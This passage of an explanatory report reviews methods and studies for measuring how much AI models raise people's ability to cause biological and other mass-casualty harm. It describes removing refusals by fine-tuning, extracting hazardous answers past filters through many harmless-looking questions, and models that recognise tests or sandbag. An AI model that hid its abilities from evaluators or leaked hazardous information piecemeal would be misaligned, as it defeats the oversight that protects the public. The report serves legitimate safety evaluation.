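The right amount of effort also depends on what the evaluator is testing, because "the model" can mean three different things.

| What the evaluator tests | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed product, with its safeguards | What can a user get from it today? | What the model could say if the safeguards failed |
| The model without safeguards | What can the model say when it does not refuse? | Whether users can get past the safeguards, and what more training would add |
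| The model after further training by its developer | How much could a skilled and well-funded group get out of it? | What an ordinary user will get |

A chatbot may refuse every question on a subject that its underlying model could discuss at length, so refusal rates describe only the product. This gap matters little to the public while the safeguards hold, but it matters a great deal if somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

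### A developer's worst-case study

People who download an open model can train it further, and they may train away its refusals. Yet developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a pair of open models, before releasing them in August 2025. OpenAI gave the larger model further training, including training away its refusals, to find out how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity. The company assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

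Scores on one set of written questions about biological threats depended heavily on which version of the model was tested. The version with safeguards scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a version that almost never refused unsafe requests, and found that this did not harm the model's general scientific ability. A third version, trained further in biology and in using a web browser, scored above the experts' approximate baseline of 20%.

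In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Extra training improved the results only slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI attributed most of the remaining failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. It estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts in private, but making them against a live system would risk discovery.

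OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below the "High" danger level. In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the rest. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the special training. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

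The study's result is still a lower bound. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data was limited and its tools were simple. It also did not add back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data, which a determined group might try to do. The comparison was biased against gpt-oss in one respect, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same special training and so underestimated their worst case.

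OpenAI also points out another weakness of comparing a new model only with existing ones. If each of ten releases scores two points higher than the last, no single release looks important, but together they raise the best available score by 20 points. The comparison with o3 is already out of date, since the open model GLM-5.2 has a higher score on SecureBio's virology test, though on a revised set of questions. Developers of new open models can reuse OpenAI's method, but its reassuring result doesn't apply to their models.

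### When no single answer is hazardous

Even a thorough search can miss the danger if the evaluator grades one answer at a time, because a series of acceptable answers can together reveal hazardous information. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that safety tests should measure what a questioner learns from the whole series.

Their measure starts from a hazardous question with a known correct answer. The evaluator records the probability that the questioner gives to that answer before consulting the model, and again afterwards. The leakage is:

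leakage = *after* × log(*after* ÷ *before*)

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the correct answer now seems. On its own, it would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. But the first questioner is now nearly sure of the answer, while the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by the final probability corrects for this, so with natural logarithms the first rise scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

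To see how the measure works, suppose Maya's friends have booked one of ten restaurants for her surprise party, and she wants to know which. The assistant that handles the booking won't name the restaurant, but it will tell her whether it has parking, a garden and a vegetarian menu. Each feature is available at five of the ten restaurants, and only one restaurant has all three.

| What Maya has learned | Restaurants left | Probability she gives the right one | Leakage |
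|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| It has parking | 5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| It also has a garden | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| It also has a vegetarian menu | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |

Each of these answers alone leaks 0.14, so a grader who scored them separately and added the scores would get 0.42. Together they leak 2.30 and spoil the surprise. A filter that blocks only the restaurant's name would let all three through.

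Leakage, like uplift, depends on what the questioner already knows. If Maya had already seen the booking, the same answers would leak nothing. A false answer that makes the truth seem less likely gets a negative leakage score, so a frightening but wrong answer doesn't count as a leak, although many model judges would flag it.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on questions that safety filters had flagged as unsafe, taken from WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. A small language model sent questions to a larger model protected by filters. Despite the filters, the small model gained information about the correct answers and often changed a wrong choice to the right one. The researchers also show mathematically that a defence which guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful to honest users, because they need some of the same facts as attackers.

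The measure is easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions, where a model's probability for each option is available. A person's beliefs are harder to record, and a real project may have many acceptable answers. A high leakage score means the questioner has become more confident in a correct answer, but they may still be unable to act on it.

### Reading concepts behind a refusal

Some researchers try to look past a model's refusal by examining its internal states. A model processes text by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers, and researchers can partly translate these numbers into words. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) used this approach to investigate whether two models that refuse equally often can differ in the hazardous concepts readable in their internal states.

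One experiment used three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older model family from Alibaba, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. The researchers gave one version of each model only safety training, and trained another on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. On 320 harmful requests, both versions complied less than 0.5% of the time on average, so an ordinary refusal test could not distinguish them.

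The researchers then gave the models 800 prompts and read their internal states at several layers and at four points in each response. For each reading, they listed the 20 words or word fragments the state most strongly favoured. A model judge counted how many of the 20 were relevant to the request and named a concrete harmful goal or a means to one.

Versions that had earlier received the harmful training had higher counts on average at all three sizes, but only by about 0.07 to 0.11 words per list, or one extra word in every ten to fifteen lists of 20. The result also depends on the translation method. With an older, simpler method, the differences were smaller in the two larger models and essentially zero in the smallest.

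These words are far from a usable answer. Suppose a bakery trains a model to keep its bread recipe secret, and a similar probe finds "yeast", "oven" and "steam" behind the refusal. The words show that the model has connected the request with baking, but they don't give the quantities, times or order of the steps, or show that the model would get any of these right.

A model also needs some representation of a harmful activity to recognise a request for it and decline. Yang and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting words for recognising harm separately from words for causing it. But a language model judge made that distinction, and people checked only whether the words were relevant. They confirmed 107 of the 110 terms the judge had marked as explicit hazards. This supports the judge's labels, but the check didn't test whether the models could explain how to do anything.

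In a separate part of the study, the researchers gave both versions a small amount of new harmful training. At the middle model size, the version that had already had harmful training then complied with about 45% of harmful requests, compared with 33% for the other version. After more of this training, the gap at that size disappeared. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore respond differently to further training, which is a reason for developers to test that response directly.

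### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators usually assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That assumption is less safe if the model can tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use. The set contained 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.

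The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling test records from records of real use, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Given one random record of each kind, it would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study did better than its older ones, so later models may well improve further.

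Models' ability to spot tests may rest partly on superficial clues. Every model tended to judge conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, whatever their purpose. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They therefore regard their scores as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, assuming the models answered honestly. They did not test that assumption. If a model concealed its ability to spot tests, its score would be only a lower bound on that ability.

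It is less clear whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changes little when they write in their reasoning that someone is testing them. But the paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

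The effect may depend on what kind of test the model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. When the model described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it described a test of its boundaries. This is a correlation in a single model, and the two kinds of reasoning may have come with different requests. If the pattern is real, recognising a test could make a model comply more or less often than it does in ordinary use, and the two effects could partly cancel in an average.

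For dangerous knowledge, the more serious possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Psychologists detect this in people by looking for scores below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing, so someone who gets only five right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this check to small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread across positions, whether or not it knows them.

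More thorough inspection does not reliably solve the problem either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests (sandbagging), and a second team tried to identify which ones did. Even when the second team could train the models further, it misjudged three of the five. Because the first team deliberately trained some models to sandbag, the exercise shows that sandbagging can be hard to detect but does not measure how often ordinary models do it.

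## What a model adds to public sources

To measure a model's uplift, an evaluator has to compare people who have the model with people who don't. The best answer the evaluator can get from the model is not a measure of uplift, even if it is confirmed to be correct.

### Uplift as a difference in chances

Let p₀ be a person's chance of succeeding at a task without the model, and p₁ the same person's chance with it. Uplift is the difference, p₁ − p₀. Researchers also report the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀, which shows how many times likelier success has become. The amount of harm depends on the difference:

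expected extra successes = attempts × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose that 200 people a year try to break into bank vaults, and 1% succeed. If a model that explains vault locks raises the success rate to 1.4%, the uplift is 0.4 percentage points and the ratio of the two rates is 1.4. The expected number of break-ins rises by 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 a year, from 2 to 2.8.

| Chance without the model | Chance with it | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes in 200 attempts |
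|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 points | 1.4 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 | 0.18 |

The last row has the highest ratio but the fewest extra successes. Evaluators should report the chance of success both with and without the model, so that readers can calculate either figure. Even a fraction of an extra success can matter a great deal if a single success could kill thousands of people.

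The formula assumes the number of attempts stays the same. If the model also encourages another 100 people to try, 300 attempts at 1.4% give 4.2 break-ins, an increase of 2.2 rather than 0.8.

Small differences in an attacker's chance of success are very hard to measure directly. A trial would need about 11,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.4%. Nobody could ethically run such a trial on real attacks, so researchers score written plans or test answers instead. These scores measure how much a model improves a plan or an answer, which is only one factor in whether an attack succeeds.

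### "It is already on the internet"

Many people doubt that uplift from language models could be more than zero. Their argument runs like this:

1. Everything the model says about the subject is already public.
2. Public information is available to anyone with an internet connection.
3. Whoever gets the information from the model could therefore have got it without the model, so p₁ equals p₀.

Everything in a hazardous answer is often public, in the sense that it exists somewhere anyone may look. But p₀ equals p₁ only if this particular person can also find, understand and use that information in the time they are willing to spend.

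Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* has a harmless example in which a model would have helped much more with understanding public information than with using it. Its reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the free public database of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The reporter found the entry but could not make sense of its codes and scores. Claude could explain the terms, but the reporter said that doing anything with the information would still have taken an exhausting amount of effort.

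*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) describes how a model, unlike an ordinary search engine, can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level, and bring up a factor the user did not know to ask about. The last may matter most, because nobody can search for a problem they don't know they have. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that getting all the information in one synthesised answer is starkly different from trying, and probably failing, to find the pieces yourself.

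These are good reasons to expect some uplift, but they don't show how much. Sandbrink left open whether the models of 2023 were any better than search engines at teaching hazardous subjects. The amount of uplift also depends on the time limit. Someone with five years in a library may learn everything a model could have explained in a week, so the uplift could be large over a week but close to zero over five years.

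A sceptic can accept that models make planning easier and still argue that planning is rarely what stops an attacker. In the vault example, suppose that half of the would-be burglars can work out a sound plan, and that 2% of those with a plan can get the tools, reach the vault and avoid the police. Then 1% of the would-be burglars succeed (50% × 2%). A model that raises the share with a sound plan to 70% has a large effect on planning, but it raises the share who succeed only to 1.4%.

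In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out that getting information is an early step in a long process, and that someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Some estimates they cite put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000 worldwide. None of the studies they reviewed had shown a statistically significant gain from using language models over using the internet. They also cite a United States commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they provided no information that wasn't already online.

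The commission's reasoning is weaker than the rest of the case because it treats a lack of novelty as a lack of uplift. The argument about later stages is much stronger, since it would hold even if models were proven to improve planning. But it depends on the 2% figure not changing. If a model also doubles that figure by helping with the later stages, the burglars' overall chance becomes 70% × 4% = 2.8%, nearly three times what it was. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how better information affects the later stages, so the question was still open in 2024.

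### The first planning studies

An early attempt to test the claim had no baseline. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without graduate-level scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified them.

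Soice and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative exercise without detailed records. It gives very little evidence about what the chatbots added to public sources, because no group tried the same task with only a search engine. The participants could also search the web on their own devices, and they had already heard experts discuss biological risks. The exercise is fair evidence that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with non-scientists.

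RAND, an American research organisation, compared attack planning with and without a language model in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three people played attackers and wrote plans for four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

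Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for operations and a 1 for biology therefore gets a 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. The lower score is appropriate because a plan whose biology doesn't work will fail even if its logistics are excellent.

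The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

Twelve teams are too few to show that the models gave no help, although this result is often taken to show that. A 95% interval calculated from the published team scores runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The study makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

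Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, for a total of 15, but the p-value covers only the main 12. Two of the extra teams had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last despite their access to a model. The third team, which was skilled at getting past safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. However, only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. According to the researchers, the team did well on biology mainly because its members read the public academic literature carefully. A team's membership seems to have mattered more than its access to a model.

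One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the web. The study therefore tested the products with their safeguards on and did not measure everything the models could provide. One team said that its model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. Teams had seven weeks, so saving time would improve a team's score only if the team used the extra hours to write a better plan.

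OpenAI ran a larger study in early 2024, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students working individually. All had internet access, and some also had GPT-4. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes two problems with the analysis. The result would have been significant without OpenAI's correction for running many tests. The scoring also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for any correct step after it, so someone who found nearly all the information could score about the same as someone who found none.

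The RAND and OpenAI studies are also not fully independent of each other. Peppin and colleagues note that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in both.

### Novices with newer models

Other researchers reached a quite different conclusion in a later RAND paper. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Like the classroom exercise, these examples don't measure uplift.

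*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study from Scale AI and SecureBio, provides better evidence. Novices attempted difficult questions from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. One cohort was ten people from fields such as English and film, who alternated between working with and without models. The other was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, who typically did one coding task each, with or without models. Participants working with models could use several together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

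Novices with models were right roughly three and a half times as often as the controls, with accuracy of over 17% compared with about 5%. Their odds of being right, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 4.16 times the controls' odds, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 28%, compared with 5% for the controls. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. That comparison favoured the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question on the virology test and similar sets, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not use models or consult colleagues.

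Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49% alone, compared with 25% for novices who had access to models. Some novices may have rejected correct answers or chosen the wrong one when the models disagreed. About half said they were unsure when they compared answers from different models. p₁ could therefore rise if people learn to use models better, even if the models don't improve.

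On one task, a long exercise in virology design, models made no measurable difference. The controls scored 58% and the novices with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper. If they are right, the models helped on other tasks partly by leading people to the right source, a step that people take for granted when they argue that the information is "already on the internet". But this was a single task with about 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

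Outside the coding and design tasks, the uplift is too large and consistent to dismiss, but all the answers came from ten people. The interval reflects uncertainty about those people's answers much better than it reflects the variety of people who might misuse a model. Some people in the cohorts also had experience testing language models, so they may have got more out of the models than a typical beginner would.

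Safeguards seem to have made little difference. About 90% of the participants with models did not mention difficulty getting past them. This is suggestive, but the researchers drew it from general comments after each task, and their published list of prompts for those comments included none specifically about refusals.

### Amazon's study of attack planning

Unlike a test question with a correct answer, a plan involves many decisions that depend on one another. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, studied planning again with 527 participants, many more than RAND had used. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In every domain except nuclear, participants had taken at least one relevant college-level course, and none had finished a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded complete beginners, who they thought could not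 act on a model's advice, and experts, who might not need it.

Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional scenario, with the goal and budget fixed in advance. The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

- The crossover group wrote a plan using an ordinary search engine on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second.
- The control group wrote a plan with the search engine and did not return.
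- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

This let the researchers measure plan creation and revision separately. They measured creation by comparing the treatment group's plans with all first-day plans written without the model, and revision by comparing each crossover participant's second plan with their first.

At least two technical experts and two experts in security or terrorism rated each plan without knowing whether the participant had used the model. Staff had already removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me". The experts judged each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated whether the whole plan would work. The researchers added another expert when ratings were far apart.

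An improvement counted as "material" uplift only if it was both statistically significant and at least 10% of the length of the scale, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It had to meet both conditions for creation and for revision. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, 20 independent tests of a useless model would have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to reach 0.25%.

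| Domain | Assisted plans rated expert-level or better for instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The chemical and radiological plans got almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for the radiological ones. The ratings in the middle column cover only plans made with the model, so they don't measure what people managed without it. A developer who reported only that column would have given the two results the same weight.

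The strict rule for material uplift reduces false alarms but can miss real effects. If a model raised the chance of success from 2% to 10%, success would be five times as likely, but the eight-point rise would not count as material. The size requirement is therefore least sensitive when success is rare, as it usually is for attacks of this kind.

The study also had no group that revised its plans without the model, so the crossover group's improvements could have come partly from four more hours of work and a second look. Requiring an effect on plan creation as well as revision makes a false alarm less likely, but the revision figures alone aren't enough to determine what the model contributed.

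Amazon's separate test of reliability was easier to pass in some domains than in others. It compared experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the share of known plots that reached the use of a weapon. For radiological weapons, that share was three of 42, so the standard was 7%. Assisted radiological plans averaged 23% and passed, but the same score would have failed the biological standard of 26% or the chemical standard of 55%. If one or two more of the radiological plots had reached the use of a weapon, the standard would have been considerably higher.

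Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the estimates of success are expert predictions. Amazon also tested its own model, which the paper does not name. Walsh warned in 2024 that such tests leave a perceived conflict of interest, but also that outside researchers may not get access to unreleased models. To its credit, Amazon published an unfavourable result. It then added safety training, updated its filters and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Outsiders would need access to both versions of the model to check this.

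The paper gives a total of 67 experts, but it also lists 46 technical experts and 32 operational ones, which makes 78. The difference of 11 equals the number of nuclear experts. The paper mentions that the nuclear and radiological experts were largely the same people, so the breakdown probably counts them twice. The group sizes also add up to 531 participants, not 527, and the paper does not explain why. A discrepancy of four people is unlikely to affect the results.

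### When the search engine contains a model

Every measurement of uplift depends on what the control group may use. Zhang and colleagues had their controls use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written summaries above the search results. Amazon similarly gave its controls a traditional search engine. This makes the comparison clean, but many people no longer search this way. Transformer counts AI search summaries among the language models that the public now uses, often for free.

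Suppose that 5% of novices can solve a problem with ordinary web pages, 12% with a search engine that includes AI summaries, and 17% with a new model. The new model's uplift over web pages is 12 percentage points, which measures how much language models have changed what novices can do. Its uplift over the search engine is five points, which measures what releasing the model would add to the tools novices already have.

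A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to use the smaller figure. Gupta and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy includes existing AI in its baseline, along with textbooks and the internet. But small increases can add up, as with the open models described earlier. A study could measure both the total increase and the latest one by using three control groups, one with plain web pages, one with AI-assisted search and one with the best existing models.

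The meaning of the sceptics' claim also depends on the baseline. In 2023, calling a chatbot "no better than a search engine" meant that it added nothing to ordinary web pages. Now that search engines have built-in models, the same claim could mean only that the chatbot is no better than those models.

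## From correct advice to practical ability

All the uplift studies described so far scored participants' written work, such as plans or answers to questions. But a person can write a good plan and still be unable to carry it out.

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A learner driver may know that a car moves off smoothly if the driver raises the clutch pedal slowly to the point where it begins to grip. This advice is correct and appears in any driving manual, but most learners still stall several times because they have to feel where that point is. After a few months they have acquired tacit knowledge, which lets them find the point without thinking, though they would struggle to explain how they do it.

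Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, repeat a distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, such as a driver's feel for the clutch. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could put into words but usually don't, such as a driving instructor's sense of when a pupil is ready for the motorway. "Communal" knowledge belongs to a group that works together, such as a racing team's pit crew. A language model can't give anyone muscle memory, but it may be able to supply judgment that experts have mentioned in scattered places but never collected in a manual. How much a model helps therefore depends on which kind the learner lacks.

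### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work. It published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

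Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a suitable method and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging for everyone, and blocked AI summaries of search results for the internet-only group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

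The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the techniques that scientists use to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. A fifth task was to measure RNA. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome as whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

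### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. The table shows how much the ratio would change if two more people with models had succeeded.

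| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Ratio with two more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Keeping cells alive | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

Two lucky people would have turned an apparent disadvantage into an apparent benefit on the core tasks, but would have made very little difference on the cell task.

The researchers had expected more successes. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the outside experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate they saw in the internet-only group, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

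The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit and better evidence against a very large one. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to somewhat lower their estimates of the risk. That seems reasonable, given that they had expected the models to more than double the success rate.

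Righetti also told the Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the success of any novices. Five completed the core tasks without a model, so the baseline for this work is low but not zero. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry a project through from start to finish. They also simplified some tasks, particularly the one with DNA.

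### Progress short of success

A pass-or-fail measure gives the same score to someone who nearly finished a task and someone who never started it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
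| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The cell task came closest, with a p-value of 0.059, and the group with models completed it about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was larger and statistically significant, with 80% of those with models completing it, compared with 63% of those without. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, and having a model may have affected who stayed.

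The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. These are not 21 separate successes for the models, because the steps within a task depend on one another. Someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a group in which more people get started can stay ahead on most of the later steps. People with models started tasks more often. Models therefore seem to have helped people get past the first obstacles, which could matter more to someone with more than eight weeks.

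Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that access helps is 85.5%.

The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. That makes it less trustworthy, because they could have seen the results and then picked the analysis that gave the most interesting answer. However, they tried several versions and got broadly similar estimates for the combined effect. A modest benefit is the best guess from these data, but the trial did not confirm one.

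### How the novices used the models

People with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. Of these people, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how an experienced person's hands move.

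Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people who had models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

Some people succeeded far more often than others, whichever tools they had. Participants could attempt the virus task only after passing the cell task, so anyone who passed both the virus task and the DNA task had completed the core. In the internet-only group, 12% passed the virus task and 18% passed the DNA task. If the two results were unrelated, only about 2% would have passed both (12% × 18%), but 6.6% did. The likely reason is that some participants were more able or persistent, and a model would have to help a lot to make up for a lack of either.

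### What the transcripts showed

After the trial, it was unclear whether the novices had good advice but lacked the manual skill to use it, or whether the advice itself was bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND tried to find out by reconstructing what each participant had done and analysing the participants' conversations with the models.

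The researchers looked closely at the DNA task, the only one in which the group with models did worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right method for joining them. A model should help most with these choices because they require only analysis on a computer, not manual skill.

In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models had requested materials, and 56 of the 60 had requested the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, so some of the 44 who failed may have used the wrong materials rather than failed at the lab work with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

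| People with models | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

Thirty-one of the 60 people made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, however good their technique. The transcripts showed that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice. Those models also handled badly worded prompts much worse than the 2026 models do. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

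A lack of manual skill can't explain all the failures, so the trial is weaker evidence than it first appears that the need for practical skill will keep protecting against misuse as models improve. Manual skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed. The 41% success rate among those 29 may overstate how often the others would have succeeded with such a plan, since the people who chose one may also have been better at laboratory work.

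The recount covers only people who had models, so it doesn't show that bad advice left them worse off than the internet-only group. In the original study, both groups requested the right materials at similar rates under the more generous way of counting. If the internet-only group chose wrongly just as often, the models' mistakes cancelled out a possible benefit at this step but did no additional harm.

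If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the people without models. This estimate assumes that everyone would have followed the advice, and that the 31 people who chose wrongly were as skilled as the 29 who chose correctly. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

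Better advice from a newer model therefore hasn't yet been shown to increase what people can do. A novice still has to ask for the advice, believe it and carry it out. Even if the model helps the novice past one mistake, the novice may then hit a problem that neither can diagnose. The only way to find out whether newer models increase practical ability is to test people using them in a laboratory.

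### How strong a barrier is inexperience?

Jia and her co-authors, who work with SecureBio, had argued a week earlier that inexperience is a weak barrier to biological misuse. They think the term "tacit knowledge" makes the whole barrier look higher than it is because it groups easy skills with very difficult ones. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

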